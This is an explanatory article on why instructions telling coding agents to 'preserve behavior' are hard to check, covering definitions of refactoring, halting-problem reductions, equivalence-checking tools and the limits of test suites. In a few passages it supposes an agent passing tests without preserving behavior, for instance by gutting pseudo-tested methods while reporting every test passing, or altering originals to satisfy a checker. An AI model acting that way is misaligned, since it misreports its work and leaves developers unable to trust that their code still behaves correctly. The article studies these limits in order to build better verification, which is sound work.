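# "Preserve behavior" instructions to coding agents and the undecidability of program equivalence

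## What an instruction to preserve behavior asks for

Refactoring means changing the internal structure of code, and migration means moving a program to another language, framework, platform or build tool. Both keep the program's observable behavior the same. Programmers do them because old code becomes hard to read, a library goes out of support, or a function is too slow. They increasingly hand the work to a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits a code repository, runs commands and tests, and works through a task in many steps.

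The instruction for such a task is usually one line, such as "refactor this, do not change behavior" or, for a migration, "port this, output must be identical". It makes the old program the reference but leaves open which differences between the two programs count. Even once somebody settles that, no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same. In practice, developers and agents run the tests and treat a pass as showing that behavior is unchanged.

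Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Refactoring*, contrast agents with the older use of language models, in which a developer gives explicit instructions and the model returns one rewritten version. An agent plans the change, makes it, tests it and repeats the process with little human help. The researchers found that agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of the 14,998 commits they made to open-source Java projects. They give two modest examples, replacing untyped `Map` declarations with fully typed ones and renaming methods across several files for consistency.

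### A function that removes duplicates

Suppose a developer points an agent at this Python function and asks for a faster version with unchanged behavior:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

The agent replaces the body with a single line:

```python
def unique(items):
    return list(set(items))
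```

The Python documentation lists removing duplicates from a sequence among the common uses of sets. The complaint about speed is common too. In *Eliminating duplicates entries from a list efficiently*, Bates (2004) answered a programmer whose loop worked but ran very slowly on lists with tens of thousands of entries. The loop compares each new item with every item already kept, so 10,000 distinct numbers require about 50 million comparisons. The set version does roughly one lookup per item.

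Both versions return `[1, 2]` on `[1, 2, 2]`. On `[3, 1, 3]`, the loop returns `[3, 1]`, in order of first appearance, while the set version returns `[1, 3]` in CPython, the standard Python implementation. A set doesn't record the position or insertion order of its elements. As steven.daprano (2020) explained on Python's issue tracker, "unordered" means that no particular order is guaranteed, although the elements always come out in some order. Another implementation could return `[3, 1]`.

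On a list of lists, such as `[[1], [1], [2]]`, the loop returns `[[1], [2]]`, but the set version stops with an error. Set elements must be hashable, meaning Python can compute a fixed number from each one and use it to find the element again. Lists are not hashable, so Python raises `TypeError: unhashable type: 'list'`, as a University of Vermont textbook shows.

The rewrite changed the order of some results, turned some results into errors, and, as intended, changed the running time. Which of these changes violates the instruction?

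### "Same inputs, same outputs"

The standard definition of refactoring goes back to a doctoral thesis, *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (Opdyke, 1992). Opdyke wanted tools that could restructure a program without introducing defects, so he had to define "without changing behavior". He treated the whole program as a function whose external interface is `main`, the function where execution starts. If `main` is called once before the refactoring and once after it, with the same set of inputs, the set of output values must be the same.

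Opdyke illustrated the definition with a circle drawn around the parts of the program that the refactoring affects. Anything inside the circle may change, provided that operations invoked from outside still have the same results and side effects, as seen from outside. The circle may take in most of the program, as when renaming a variable that appears everywhere, or a few lines of one function. The definition therefore allows a programmer to simplify expressions, delete dead code, or add functions that nothing refers to. A 2004 Cisco Press chapter on reasons to change software illustrates the last case with a CD player program, where a new method changes no behavior until something calls it.

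A program can compile and still not meet Opdyke's definition. In his example, a class inherits a function F1 from its parent and has its own function F2, with the same argument and return types. A third function, F3, calls F1. If F2 is renamed to F1, the compiler reports no error, but F3 now calls the renamed function instead of the inherited one. F3's behavior changes if the two functions do different things.

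Even this first definition left some differences out. Moving a variable from one class to another can change an object's size in memory or the order of its parts there, and a C++ program can inspect both. Opdyke excluded programs that depend on such details, which he said programmers generally consider bad style. This was a sensible choice for his purposes, but it did not follow from the words "same inputs, same outputs".

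The wording most programmers know came later, from Fowler's book on refactoring, and he repeats it in *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004). The noun means a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior"; the verb means restructuring software by a series of such changes, under the same condition. Fowler kept these definitions in the book's second edition, and in the chapter excerpted as O'Reilly's *Principles in Refactoring* he notes that practitioners often use the word very loosely. The survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, uses the strict sense, in which repeatedly polishing code counts as refactoring only if the work has a structural aim and is also meant to preserve behavior.

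Fowler's "observable" is more flexible than Opdyke's inputs and outputs because it can cover a web response or a file on disk as well as a return value. But it doesn't specify who is observing. The Code Whisperer's *What is Refactoring* attributes much of the confusion about the term "refactoring" to this "harmless-looking phrase". Strictly speaking, almost any non-trivial edit risks changing something somebody could observe.

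### Choosing what to observe

The definition becomes usable once it includes the observer. An observable interface, O for short, is the set of outputs and effects that someone compares when calling two programs the same: return values, errors, files written, web responses. Let P be the old program and N the new one, and let O(P) and O(N) be what each of them shows through that interface. Then N preserves P when

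O(N) = O(P) on every permitted input.

Two programs that satisfy this are equivalent relative to O. Any input on which the original and changed programs observably differ is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the equivalence.

The definition has two blanks to fill in, the interface and the permitted inputs, and the verdict on the duplicate-removal function depends on both.

| What the developer compares | Permitted inputs | Is the set version equivalent to the loop? |
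| --- | --- | --- |
| Which elements come back, in any order | Lists of integers | Yes |
| The returned list, order included | Lists of integers | No: `[3, 1, 3]` is a counterexample |
| Which elements come back, in any order | Any list | No: `[[1], [1], [2]]` raises an error |
| Which elements come back, and the running time | Lists of integers | No: any long list of distinct numbers |

The code is the same in all four rows. Sometimes the developer says explicitly which behavior matters. In *Uniquifying a list*, Chase (2006) asked a Python mailing list for a good way to remove duplicates and suggested `list(set(myList))` as one candidate. He said the order of the result didn't matter, so the order of `[1, 3]` would not have broken anything for him.

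Without such a remark, the running time is the easiest difference to dismiss, because a developer who asks for a faster function with the same behavior has already excluded speed from O. The request doesn't exclude order, and Python treats `[3, 1]` and `[1, 3]` as unequal, so by default the set version breaks the instruction on `[3, 1, 3]`. The error on nested lists matters only if someone passes nested lists to the function. If a type annotation or a comment restricts the input to integers, that difference falls outside the permitted inputs. Otherwise, somebody has to check the callers.

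Opdyke's circle helps explain how looking at the callers can also move the boundary. If the circle contains only `unique`, the order of the result is visible from outside. That order is no longer visible if the circle also contains a report generator that calls `unique` and sorts the result before printing. An edit that changes the order can therefore change the behavior of the function while preserving the behavior of the program.

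Renaming works the same way. In *Is Changing Interfaces Refactoring*, Fowler (2007) says that changing an interface is a refactoring provided that the programmer changes all the callers too. An agent can rename `unique` to `remove_duplicates` throughout a private repository and preserve the program's behavior. If `unique` belongs to a published library, its callers are in other people's code, which the agent can't change, and Fowler counts the interface as part of what outsiders observe. He adds that some calls are hard to find even inside one codebase, because a program can store a function's name as text or assemble it while running.

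If the developer puts everything observable into O, the instruction to preserve behavior becomes impossible to follow when the task is to make a function faster, because running time is observable. Some programs also behave differently from one run to the next. CPython mixes a random value into the hashes of strings, by default a new one each time it starts, so `list(set(["b", "a", "c"]))` may come back in different orders on different runs. If O includes order, the new function would not even be equivalent to itself.

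One repair is to compare sets of possible outcomes, but then someone must decide whether the new code may lose some of the old outcomes. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* gives an example with two threads, which are parts of a program running at the same time. The original code sets x to 1, does an unrelated calculation, and copies x into y. The refactored code sets y to 1 straight away. If another thread sets x to 2 in the meantime, the original sometimes ends with y equal to 2. The new version never does, though all its outcomes were possible under the old code. The article calls the refactoring valid because nobody can rely on a particular timing, but adds that a developer might still be surprised that a value that used to vary no longer does.

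Migration also requires deciding how to compare results across two languages. The loop can be ported to JavaScript with that language's own set type, as `[...new Set(items)]`. This turns `[3, 1, 3]` into `[3, 1]`, since JavaScript sets keep insertion order, and nested lists raise no error either. But JavaScript treats two separately created arrays as different even when their contents match, so the port removes nothing from `[[1], [1], [2]]`. That violates "Output must be identical", at least if nested lists are permitted inputs. The phrase does not specify which Python value corresponds to which JavaScript value, or whether differently worded error messages count as the same error.

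### How tests enter

A test suite is a finite set of automated checks, each comparing the program's behavior on a chosen input with an expected result. For the duplicate-removal function, one check might be

```python
assert unique([1, 2, 2]) == [1, 2]
```

The line specifies both an input and an observable interface. Because it compares lists with `==`, order matters. If it compared `set(unique([1, 2, 2]))` with `{1, 2}` instead, the check would ignore order.

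According to *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026), programmers typically check that a refactoring preserved behavior by compiling the result and running the test suite. One of the paper's cases, from the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA, shows how running the code can reveal an error that compiling misses. A small Java program has an empty array. It prints the array's first element if a condition is true and "ok" otherwise. The condition is false, so it prints "ok". The tool's automatic refactoring moved this code into a new function and passed the array's first element as an argument. The new program compiled, but it crashed when run because Java evaluates arguments before it enters a function, and the array had no first element to read.

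Gheyi and colleagues collected 41 behavior changes of this sort from bug reports for refactoring tools. For each change, they wrote one test that passes on the original program and fails on the refactored one. Each test is a counterexample that anyone who doubts the change can run.

A coding agent uses tests both during its work and at the end. It reads the function and the surrounding code, edits, runs the test suite, reads the failures, and edits again until every test passes. Developers sometimes put this routine into reusable instructions, which Liang and colleagues call skills: establish a failing test, make a small edit, rerun the tests, and inspect any regressions (things that worked before the edit and no longer do). In a migration, the old program can supply the expected results, because the agent or its tooling can run it on an input and record the output.

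In the duplicate-removal task, if the suite contains only the check on `[1, 2, 2]`, the set version passes on the first run and the agent stops. If the suite also checks that `unique([3, 1, 3])` returns `[3, 1]`, the run fails. After seeing the expected and actual lists, the agent may switch to `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which removes duplicates with a dictionary. Dictionaries keep insertion order in current versions of Python, so this version passes both checks, and it is still fast. Like the set version, though, it raises an error on a list of lists. The agent will find that error only if the suite includes such a case or the agent thinks to try one.

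Passing tests are thus a measurable proxy for equivalence. Opdyke had hoped for a stronger assurance. He gave each refactoring a set of preconditions, facts about the program that guarantee the change is safe if they hold, so that a tool could check them before changing the code. This was simple for most of his refactorings, but he reported that a few have one or more preconditions that are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether they hold.

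## Why no general procedure can decide program equivalence

Opdyke's undecidable preconditions are one instance of a wider limit. No tool can take the text of any two programs, always finish, and correctly determine whether they are equivalent, even if it compares only the values the programs return. The proof shows that such a tool could also decide a question about single programs that no algorithm can decide.

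### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program M and any input w, whether M eventually stops or runs forever on w. Running M on w shows which only if M stops. If M is still running after an hour, it might stop a minute later or never.

The core of the proof that no algorithm solves this problem goes back to a paper that Alan Turing published in 1936–37, although Turing never used the word "halting". Suppose somebody had written a function `halts(program, data)` that always returns the right answer. Then anyone could write this:

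```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

`contrary` takes the text of a program and uses `halts` to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. `contrary` then loops forever if `halts` returns yes, and stops if `halts` returns no. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what `halts` returned, so a correct `halts` cannot exist. The argument assumes a computer that never runs out of memory.

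### Deleting a call whose result nobody uses

Take any program M and input w, and build two functions:

```python
def run_first(n):
    run(M, w)
    return 0

def zero(n):
    return 0
```

Here `run(M, w)` executes M on w and discards its output. If M halts, `run_first` returns 0 for every n, as `zero` does. Otherwise `run_first` never returns, so the two functions differ on every n. They are therefore equivalent exactly when M halts on w.

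A tool that decided equivalence would therefore decide halting too. Someone who wanted to know whether M halts on w could write out the two functions, which doesn't require running M, and give them to the tool. Since no algorithm decides halting, none decides equivalence. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

A pair like this could arise in ordinary code cleanup. An agent editing `run_first` could notice that the result of `run(M, w)` is never used and delete the call. That edit preserves behavior only if the call would eventually have returned.

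A developer might reply that code which hangs is broken anyway, and ask only about programs that always return. The problem is still undecidable.

### Programs that always return

Replace `run_first` with a function that runs M for a limited time:

```python
def stopped_by(n):
    if halts_within(M, w, n):
        return 1
    return 0
```

`halts_within` runs M on w for at most n steps and checks whether M has halted by then. This takes finite time, so `stopped_by` returns on every input. If M never halts, `stopped_by` always returns 0 and is equivalent to `zero`. If M halts at step k, `stopped_by` returns 0 for every n below k and 1 from k onwards. This time the two functions are equivalent exactly when M never halts, so a tool that decided equivalence for programs that always return could again be used to decide halting.

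Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, gives essentially this construction. Primitive recursive functions are those a programmer can write using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. These functions always return. The class is very large, and Matos points out that it includes every function whose running time stays below some primitive recursive bound.

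The first input on which `stopped_by` and `zero` differ can be arbitrarily large, because M can run for any number of steps before it stops. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every k from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to k have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Suppose M checks k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, stopping at the first failure, with the check of k counted as step k. The conjecture is false, but its smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, so a tester who compared the two programs on the first 900 million inputs would see no difference.

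### When the original is already known

In a refactoring, the original program is fixed and only the candidate varies. Even a checker built for one particular original is impossible in general, by a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, and equivalence to the original is one.

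"Computes the same function as the original" is a property of this kind, since the original has it and many other programs don't. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (2017) restates the theorem in a form that fits refactoring closely: if all programs are grouped by the function they compute, no algorithm decides membership in any group. The acceptable results of a refactoring, judged by the function they compute, form one such group.

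The proof only needs a small change to `run_first`. For the duplicate-removal function `unique`, the troublesome candidate is

```python
def candidate(items):
    run(M, w)
    return unique(items)
```

which is equivalent to `unique` exactly when M halts on w. Any original that returns on at least one input could take the place of `unique`. If the original never returns on any input, `run_first` itself can be the candidate, and it is equivalent exactly when M never halts.

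Whether a refactoring preserves behavior remains undecidable even if the candidate must return whenever the original does. Suppose the candidate returns `None` if M halts within `len(items)` steps and `unique(items)` otherwise. It is then equivalent to `unique` exactly when M never halts. Matos notes that Rice's theorem as a whole is false for primitive recursive functions, which always terminate. For example, we can decide whether such a function returns 0 on input 0 by running it. But he proves that it is undecidable whether such a function returns 0 on every input.

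The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which a tool can always answer. It does apply to language models, because a model and its tools together are a computer program. A better model may judge more pairs of programs correctly, but no model will judge all of them correctly.

### Finding a difference and confirming that there is none

If two programs always return, we can look for a difference by running both on 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, comparing the results each time. This search eventually finds a difference if there is one, but if the programs are equivalent it runs forever, because matching results on finitely many inputs don't prove that the programs match on every input. Fuzzing is a search of this kind with automatically generated inputs.

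Logicians sort such problems by the form of the claim. "For every n, the old and new programs return the same value" puts one "for every" in front of something a computer can check, a form called Π1. Its negation, "for some n, they return different values", has the form Σ1. Searching long enough will confirm any true Σ1 claim. A problem is decidable exactly when it can be stated in both forms, a standard result that *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete* (2024) restates.

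Matos proves that equivalence of primitive recursive functions is Π1-complete, which means that it is a Π1 problem and that every other Π1 problem reduces to it. One such problem is whether a program runs forever. A procedure that could confirm every true equivalence could therefore also confirm that a program never halts, whenever that is true. Running the program confirms that it halts if it does, so the two together would solve the halting problem.

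If the programs may run forever, the search can no longer finish one input before starting the next, because it might get stuck. It can instead run a few steps on each input and resume it later. This still finds every input on which both programs return and disagree. But it cannot always confirm a difference in which one program returns and the other hangs, because a program that hasn't returned yet may still do so. `run_first` and `zero` differ in this way whenever M never stops.

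Equivalence now means that for every input, either both programs run forever or there is some number of steps after which both have returned the same value. Matos rewrites this as a "for every" followed by a "there is" and then a checkable condition. That form is called Π2, and he shows that the problem is Π2-complete. No general procedure here can confirm every true equivalence, or every true difference. The first task would require recognizing when `stopped_by` always returns 0, and the second when `run_first` hangs, which both amount to recognizing that M never halts.

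Testers use a time limit to handle programs that hang. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) compared ported programs with their originals on exit status, output bytes, changes to files, and whether the program timed out. If "no answer within ten seconds" counts as an output, the comparison on any one input finishes, and equivalence is a Π1 problem again. But running time then becomes part of the observable interface, at least near the limit, so a correct but slower version can fail.

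### Proofs about particular pairs

Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for all pairs of programs, but it is still possible to prove that two particular programs agree on infinitely many inputs. For example, a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n gives the same result as the formula n(n + 1)/2. Both give 0 at n = 0. Going from n to n + 1 adds n + 1 to the loop's total, and it adds the same amount to the formula's value, since (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 − n(n + 1)/2 = n + 1. By induction, the two agree for every whole number n ≥ 0.

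Coding agents can now produce much harder proofs than this. Ye and colleagues gave agents functions written in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs, and asked for a faster version of each with a proof that it returns the same result on every valid input. Lean's kernel checked each proof in a fresh copy of the code, so an agent could not succeed by altering the original or adding assumptions. The agents produced faster versions with valid proofs for 156 of the 189 functions.

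One of those functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The original tries both taking and skipping each element, so it makes 2^n branches on an increasing list of n elements. The agent's version fills in a table, visits on the order of n² entries, and ran more than 4,000 times faster. To prove the two equal, the agent needed a lemma relating each table lookup to the original's recursion, for every remaining part of the list and every possible preceding element.

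The researchers also had agents port existing C, C++, Go and Rust applications to Lean and then speed up 17 of the ports. One of the 92 proved rewrites sped up code that removes duplicates from a list. The original version filtered and rebuilt the list after every insertion. The new version makes a single pass with a hash set and, unlike `list(set(items))`, returns the same elements in the same order as the original.

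These proofs connect the fast Lean code to the slow Lean code, but the connection back to the original application rests on tests. The study also excluded functions that perform input and output or call code outside Lean, because Lean does not define what those do. The proofs therefore did not cover a large part of what developers mean by a program's behavior.

An agent that fails to find a proof learns little from the failure. As Ye and colleagues note, the rewrite may be wrong, or it may be right and the proof incomplete. A stronger proof system would reduce this uncertainty but could never remove it. Suppose a system of checkable proofs never proved anything false and had a proof for every true equivalence between programs that always return. One could then search for a proof that two such programs are equivalent while also searching for an input on which they differ. One of the searches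 would always succeed, which would decide equivalence. Since that is impossible, any system of checkable proofs that proves nothing false must miss some true equivalences.

### Restricted programs

Equivalence is decidable if the programs are simple enough. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of states and no other memory. To compare two deterministic automata with 10 and 12 states, a tool feeds both the same symbols and tracks which of the 120 possible pairs of states they are in. If it reaches a pair in which one automaton accepts the input and the other rejects it, it has found a counterexample. If it visits every reachable pair without finding one, the automata are equivalent. Basic regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to validate things like postal codes, translate into finite automata, so a tool can check whether an agent's simplification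 of such a pattern is equivalent to the original without relying on tests.

A little more memory can make the problem undecidable. If the automata have a stack, equivalence is still decidable for deterministic ones, and Géraud Sénizergues won the Gödel Prize for the difficult proof. Equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic automata with a stack, which may have several possible next moves.

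Equivalence is also decidable for code that has no loops or recursion and works on numbers of fixed size. The same is true if the loops have a known maximum number of repetitions, since a tool can write the repetitions out one after another. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra et al., 2026) applied this to eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel, which accepts them only if their execution is bounded. A language model translated 115 of them from C to Rust, and the researchers compared each translation with its original by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual values and collects a formula for the result of each path. A solver then searched for an input on which the return values, stored data or output events would differ. If no such input exists, the programs are equivalent under the tool's model of execution.

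This worked for 109 of the 115 programs. For three others, the tool proved only some of the entry points equivalent. The remaining three were too large for it to reach a verdict, so checking equivalence can be infeasible even when it is decidable.

The comparison also excluded executions that trigger certain defects in the C original. Dasu and colleagues describe a program called `biosnoop` that truncates command names because it passes the size of a pointer (8 bytes) instead of the size of the array (16 bytes). A fully equivalent translation would truncate them too. The solver can find differences between the original and the translation, but it cannot determine whether the translation introduced a bug or fixed one.

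### Checking one change at a time

Outside these restricted classes, a tool can still be useful if it reports equivalence only when it has a proof and otherwise answers "unknown". Tool builders have done this in several ways, some of which are now used on code that models wrote.

Translation validation checks each output of a translator instead of proving the translator correct in advance. Alive2, for example, checks changes that the LLVM compiler makes to code. According to *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), it turns both versions into logical constraints and has a solver search for an input on which they differ, but only for chosen number sizes and with loops unrolled to a fixed depth. It misses a difference that first appears in a later iteration, much as testing `stopped_by` up to some n misses a later step k.

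In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) removed that bound for translations by language models. They compiled the C program and its Rust translation to LLVM's intermediate language, then had AI agents write a proof relating the two. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proof, so nobody had to trust the agents. Of 519 translations, the method proved 486 correct and three wrong, leaving 30 unresolved. On average, a validation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91.

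Kim and colleagues prove refinement, which means that everything the Rust program can do, the C program could also have done. Refinement is weaker than equivalence because it doesn't require the reverse, so it permits changes like the one in the two-thread example from XP123, where the new code lost one of the old outcomes. It also lets the translator choose any behavior wherever the C program has undefined behavior, such as a division by zero, because C then allows any result.

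Regression verification compares a program with its own previous version. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls* (2022) explains how to do this by verifying a single new program, which calls both versions on the same input, and proving that their results always match. This works only if the developer wanted all the results to match. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) discusses a C function, `shrink`, that should trim both the width and the height of a box but forgets the height. Fixing it changes the height, so the two versions are not equivalent, even though a caller that reads only the width can't observe the change.

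Their tool checks equivalence from the caller's side. A language model proposes a contract for the old `shrink`. In this example, the contract requires the width to decrease by 2 and leaves the height unspecified. A verifier confirms that the old code obeys the contract, then puts the contract in place of the old code and checks that the new code gives the same width. A bad guess by the model wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, provided that the verifier is sound. The tool can still report a difference that isn't real, because a loose contract permits results that the old code never gives. It gave no false proofs of equivalence on the pairs it decided from a public collection of C programs. The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions terminate, so it does not cover an edit that makes the new version hang, as `run_first` may.

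Opdyke designed rule-based refactorings with preconditions before coding agents existed. When a precondition is undecidable, the tool has to check something stricter, so it will refuse some harmless changes. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026), a language model decides what to rename but can change the code only through a programming environment's rename command. The command first checks that the new name won't hide another variable or change which method a call reaches. The second check covers the mistake in Opdyke's example, where renaming F2 to F1 silently redirected a call.

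A tool can also follow a rule-based change with a proof. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, 2026) presents a tool that moves a block of Rust code into a new function and, for a supported part of the language, generates a proof that the old and new code are equivalent. The proof is optional because it takes far longer than the refactoring, which takes only milliseconds. All of these guarantees depend on the tool's own code being correct, and refactoring tools do have bugs.

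### Real computers are finite

The halting proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A deterministic program on a machine with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to an exact earlier configuration, after which it repeats forever. In principle, then, somebody could decide halting for every real machine by watching for a repeat, and decide equivalence by running both programs on every possible input. The theorem's relevance to developers therefore needs further explanation.

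The objection is mathematically correct but of little use to the developer. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and a tester should try them all, since this takes under five seconds at a billion comparisons a second. At the same rate, testing a function of one 64-bit number would take about 585 years. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 inputs, which would take about 10^22 years, and `unique` has even more because it accepts a list of any length. Watching for a repeated configuration is also impractical, since a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits.

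Tools like the one by Dasu and colleagues can solve finite problems without trying every input, because they reason about formulas. For example, they can show that `x + y` and `y + x` agree without testing all 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers. But no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether two loop-free logic circuits always agree is coNP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the circuits. Equivalence is therefore decidable for finite problems, but someone waiting to merge an agent's edit may still not get an answer in time.

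### Most known failures were easy to exhibit

Undecidability also doesn't explain every failure to preserve behavior. When an agent replaces the body of `unique` with `list(set(items))`, one call on `[3, 1, 3]` in CPython is enough to show that the behavior changed, and the agent could have made that call despite the theorem.

Many of the differences researchers report are of this kind. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) ran old and new code on generated inputs and found non-equivalent refactorings by all six models it examined, which had explicit instructions to avoid unsafe rewriting. A single test was enough to expose each behavior change in Gheyi and colleagues' collection. Benchmarks of whole-repository migration, such as *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), also look for differences by running chosen cases.

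This evidence is biased, though, because differences that are hard to find are less likely to be reported. Two earlier tools, one based on symbolic testing and one on bounded checking, miss the counterexamples to three wrong translations that Kim and colleagues discovered. Charalambous and colleagues found nine pairs of differing programs that a benchmark had labeled equivalent. Still, a better tool found the differences in both cases.

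## What a passing test suite shows about equivalence

A test suite checks finitely many inputs, so for every suite there are programs that pass it and differ from the original somewhere else. If the suite for `unique` checks only `[1, 2, 2]` and `[3, 1, 3]`, this function passes:

```python
def lookup(items):
    if items == [1, 2, 2]:
        return [1, 2]
    if items == [3, 1, 3]:
        return [3, 1]
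    return []
```

It returns the wrong answer on `[5]`. A third check would rule it out, but a version with a third `if` could still pass. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey by Zhu, Hall and May, begins with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

An agent is unlikely to submit `lookup`, but the `dict.fromkeys` version of `unique` passes the same two checks and still fails on nested lists.

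### What a pass and a failure establish

A passing test shows that the new program gave the expected result on one input, in the respects the test checked. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java method, `getTokenList`, that copied an array into a new list and returned the list. A refactoring replaced the copying with a call to `Arrays.asList`. The elements are the same, so a test that compares them passes. But the new list has a fixed size and shares its storage with the original array. A caller that adds an element now gets an exception, and one that replaces an element also changes the array inside the object. A test detects these differences only if it modifies the returned list.

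A failing test can establish more than a passing suite, because one counterexample refutes equivalence, but only if the test checks behavior the developer wanted to protect. If an agent renames `getTokenList` throughout a private codebase, a test that still uses the old name no longer compiles, although the program behaves as before. A test that depends on something that varies between runs, such as the order of a Python set of strings, can fail even on the unchanged original. A failure therefore counts against the edit when the original reliably passes the same test and the test checks only the observable interface.

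Ayub and colleagues built a tool that avoids the naming problem. A language model writes a class that reaches the changed code through public methods present in both versions, then writes tests for that class. The tool runs the same tests before and after the change. The researchers tried it on 183 commits from seven Java projects that they had labeled by hand. Every commit the tool flagged as changing behavior did change it, but the tool classified only about 76% of the commits correctly. All its errors were behavior changes that its tests did not reveal.

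### When a finite test set is enough

For some classes of programs, finitely many tests do settle equivalence. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, give a definition that goes back to William Howden in 1976 and to Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin in 1982. With P as the old program and N as the new one, a test set T is reliable if

N(x) = P(x) for every x in T implies that N and P are equivalent.

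A finite reliable set exists for any two programs that always return. One counterexample is enough if they differ, and even the empty set is reliable if they are equivalent, since there is no difference to find. But the tester has to know which case holds to choose the set. A general method for producing reliable sets would decide equivalence, because one could run both programs on the set and compare their outputs. The previous section showed that equivalence is undecidable, so no such method exists.

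Passing tests show more if the tester already knows something about the candidate. Take the loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n and the formula n(n + 1)/2, and suppose the tester knows that both are polynomials in n of degree at most 2. Their difference is then also a polynomial of degree at most 2, which has at most two roots unless it is zero everywhere. The loop and the formula both give 0, 1 and 3 at n = 0, 1 and 2, so they agree for every n, and no proof by induction is needed. Without the limit on degree, the same three tests show much less. The formula n(n + 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2) also gives 0, 1 and 3, but at n = 3 it gives 12 instead of the correct sum, 6.

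Testing can also establish whether two finite automata are equivalent. If deterministic automata with 10 and 12 states differ, they differ on some string of at most 20 symbols. With a two-symbol alphabet there are about 2.1 million such strings, and testing them all shows whether the automata are equivalent. If the second automaton had more states, the first difference might appear only on a longer string. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, accepts that the general problem has no solution and restricts his method to control structures that a finite-state machine can model. Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000), in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, obtain finite test sets that each distinguish any two different functions fitting a given recursive template.

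Bergadano and Gunetti consider a tester who can list the plausible alternatives to the original program. Their procedure picks an alternative that agrees with the original on all the tests so far and looks for an input on which the two differ. If it finds one, it adds that input to the tests; if none exists, the alternative is equivalent and is removed from the list. Suppose the permitted inputs to `unique` are lists of integers, and the alternatives are `list(items)`, `list(set(items))` and `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. The first, which removes nothing, might lead to the test `[1, 2, 2]`. The second leads to `[3, 1, 3]`, and the third is equivalent. Bergadano and Gunetti prove that the procedure rules out every non-equivalent program on the list if the list is finite and equivalence is decidable for the programs on it.

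Mutation testing builds such a list automatically by planting small faults in the original, for example by changing `not in` to `in`. It usually relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which detect single small faults will also detect combinations of them.

An agent's rewrite doesn't have to belong to any of these classes. The set version of `unique` is not a small change to the loop, and an agent asked for a faster program may choose a different algorithm. The developer can't guarantee that the result will be a low-degree polynomial, a small automaton or one of three listed alternatives.

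### Why running a line does not check it

Developers who cannot compute a reliable set often measure how much of the program their tests run. Statement coverage is the percentage of statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage also counts whether the tests took each branch of a decision, such as the true and false cases of an `if`. Path coverage requires the tests to follow every route through the program, which no finite suite can do for `unique` because its loop can repeat any number of times.

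The check on `[1, 2, 2]` by itself gives the original `unique` 100% statement and branch coverage, because the first two items satisfy the `if` condition and the third does not. But the set version also passes that check.

Code also counts as covered when a test runs it without checking the result. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, looked for such code in 21 Java projects. They took 28,808 methods that the projects' test suites ran, and emptied each one or made it return a fixed value. For 2,540 methods (9%), no test failed. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects.

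One test the researchers found, in Apache Commons IO, wrote data to an object that should copy it to two output streams, then checked that the streams matched. When the researchers emptied the `write` method, the test still passed because both streams were empty. Another test, in Commons Codec, called a comparison method on a list of name pairs but didn't check the results. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they discovered that the first pair in the list was wrong. An agent could have deleted the body of either method during a cleanup and still reported that every test passed.

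A mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail, so it depends on what the tests compare. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which is about assurance for agent-produced software, treats it as a stronger criterion than coverage. But some planted changes leave the program equivalent to the original, and no correct test can fail on those. Zhu and colleagues' definition excludes them from the count, so computing the score requires deciding which changed programs are equivalent to the original.

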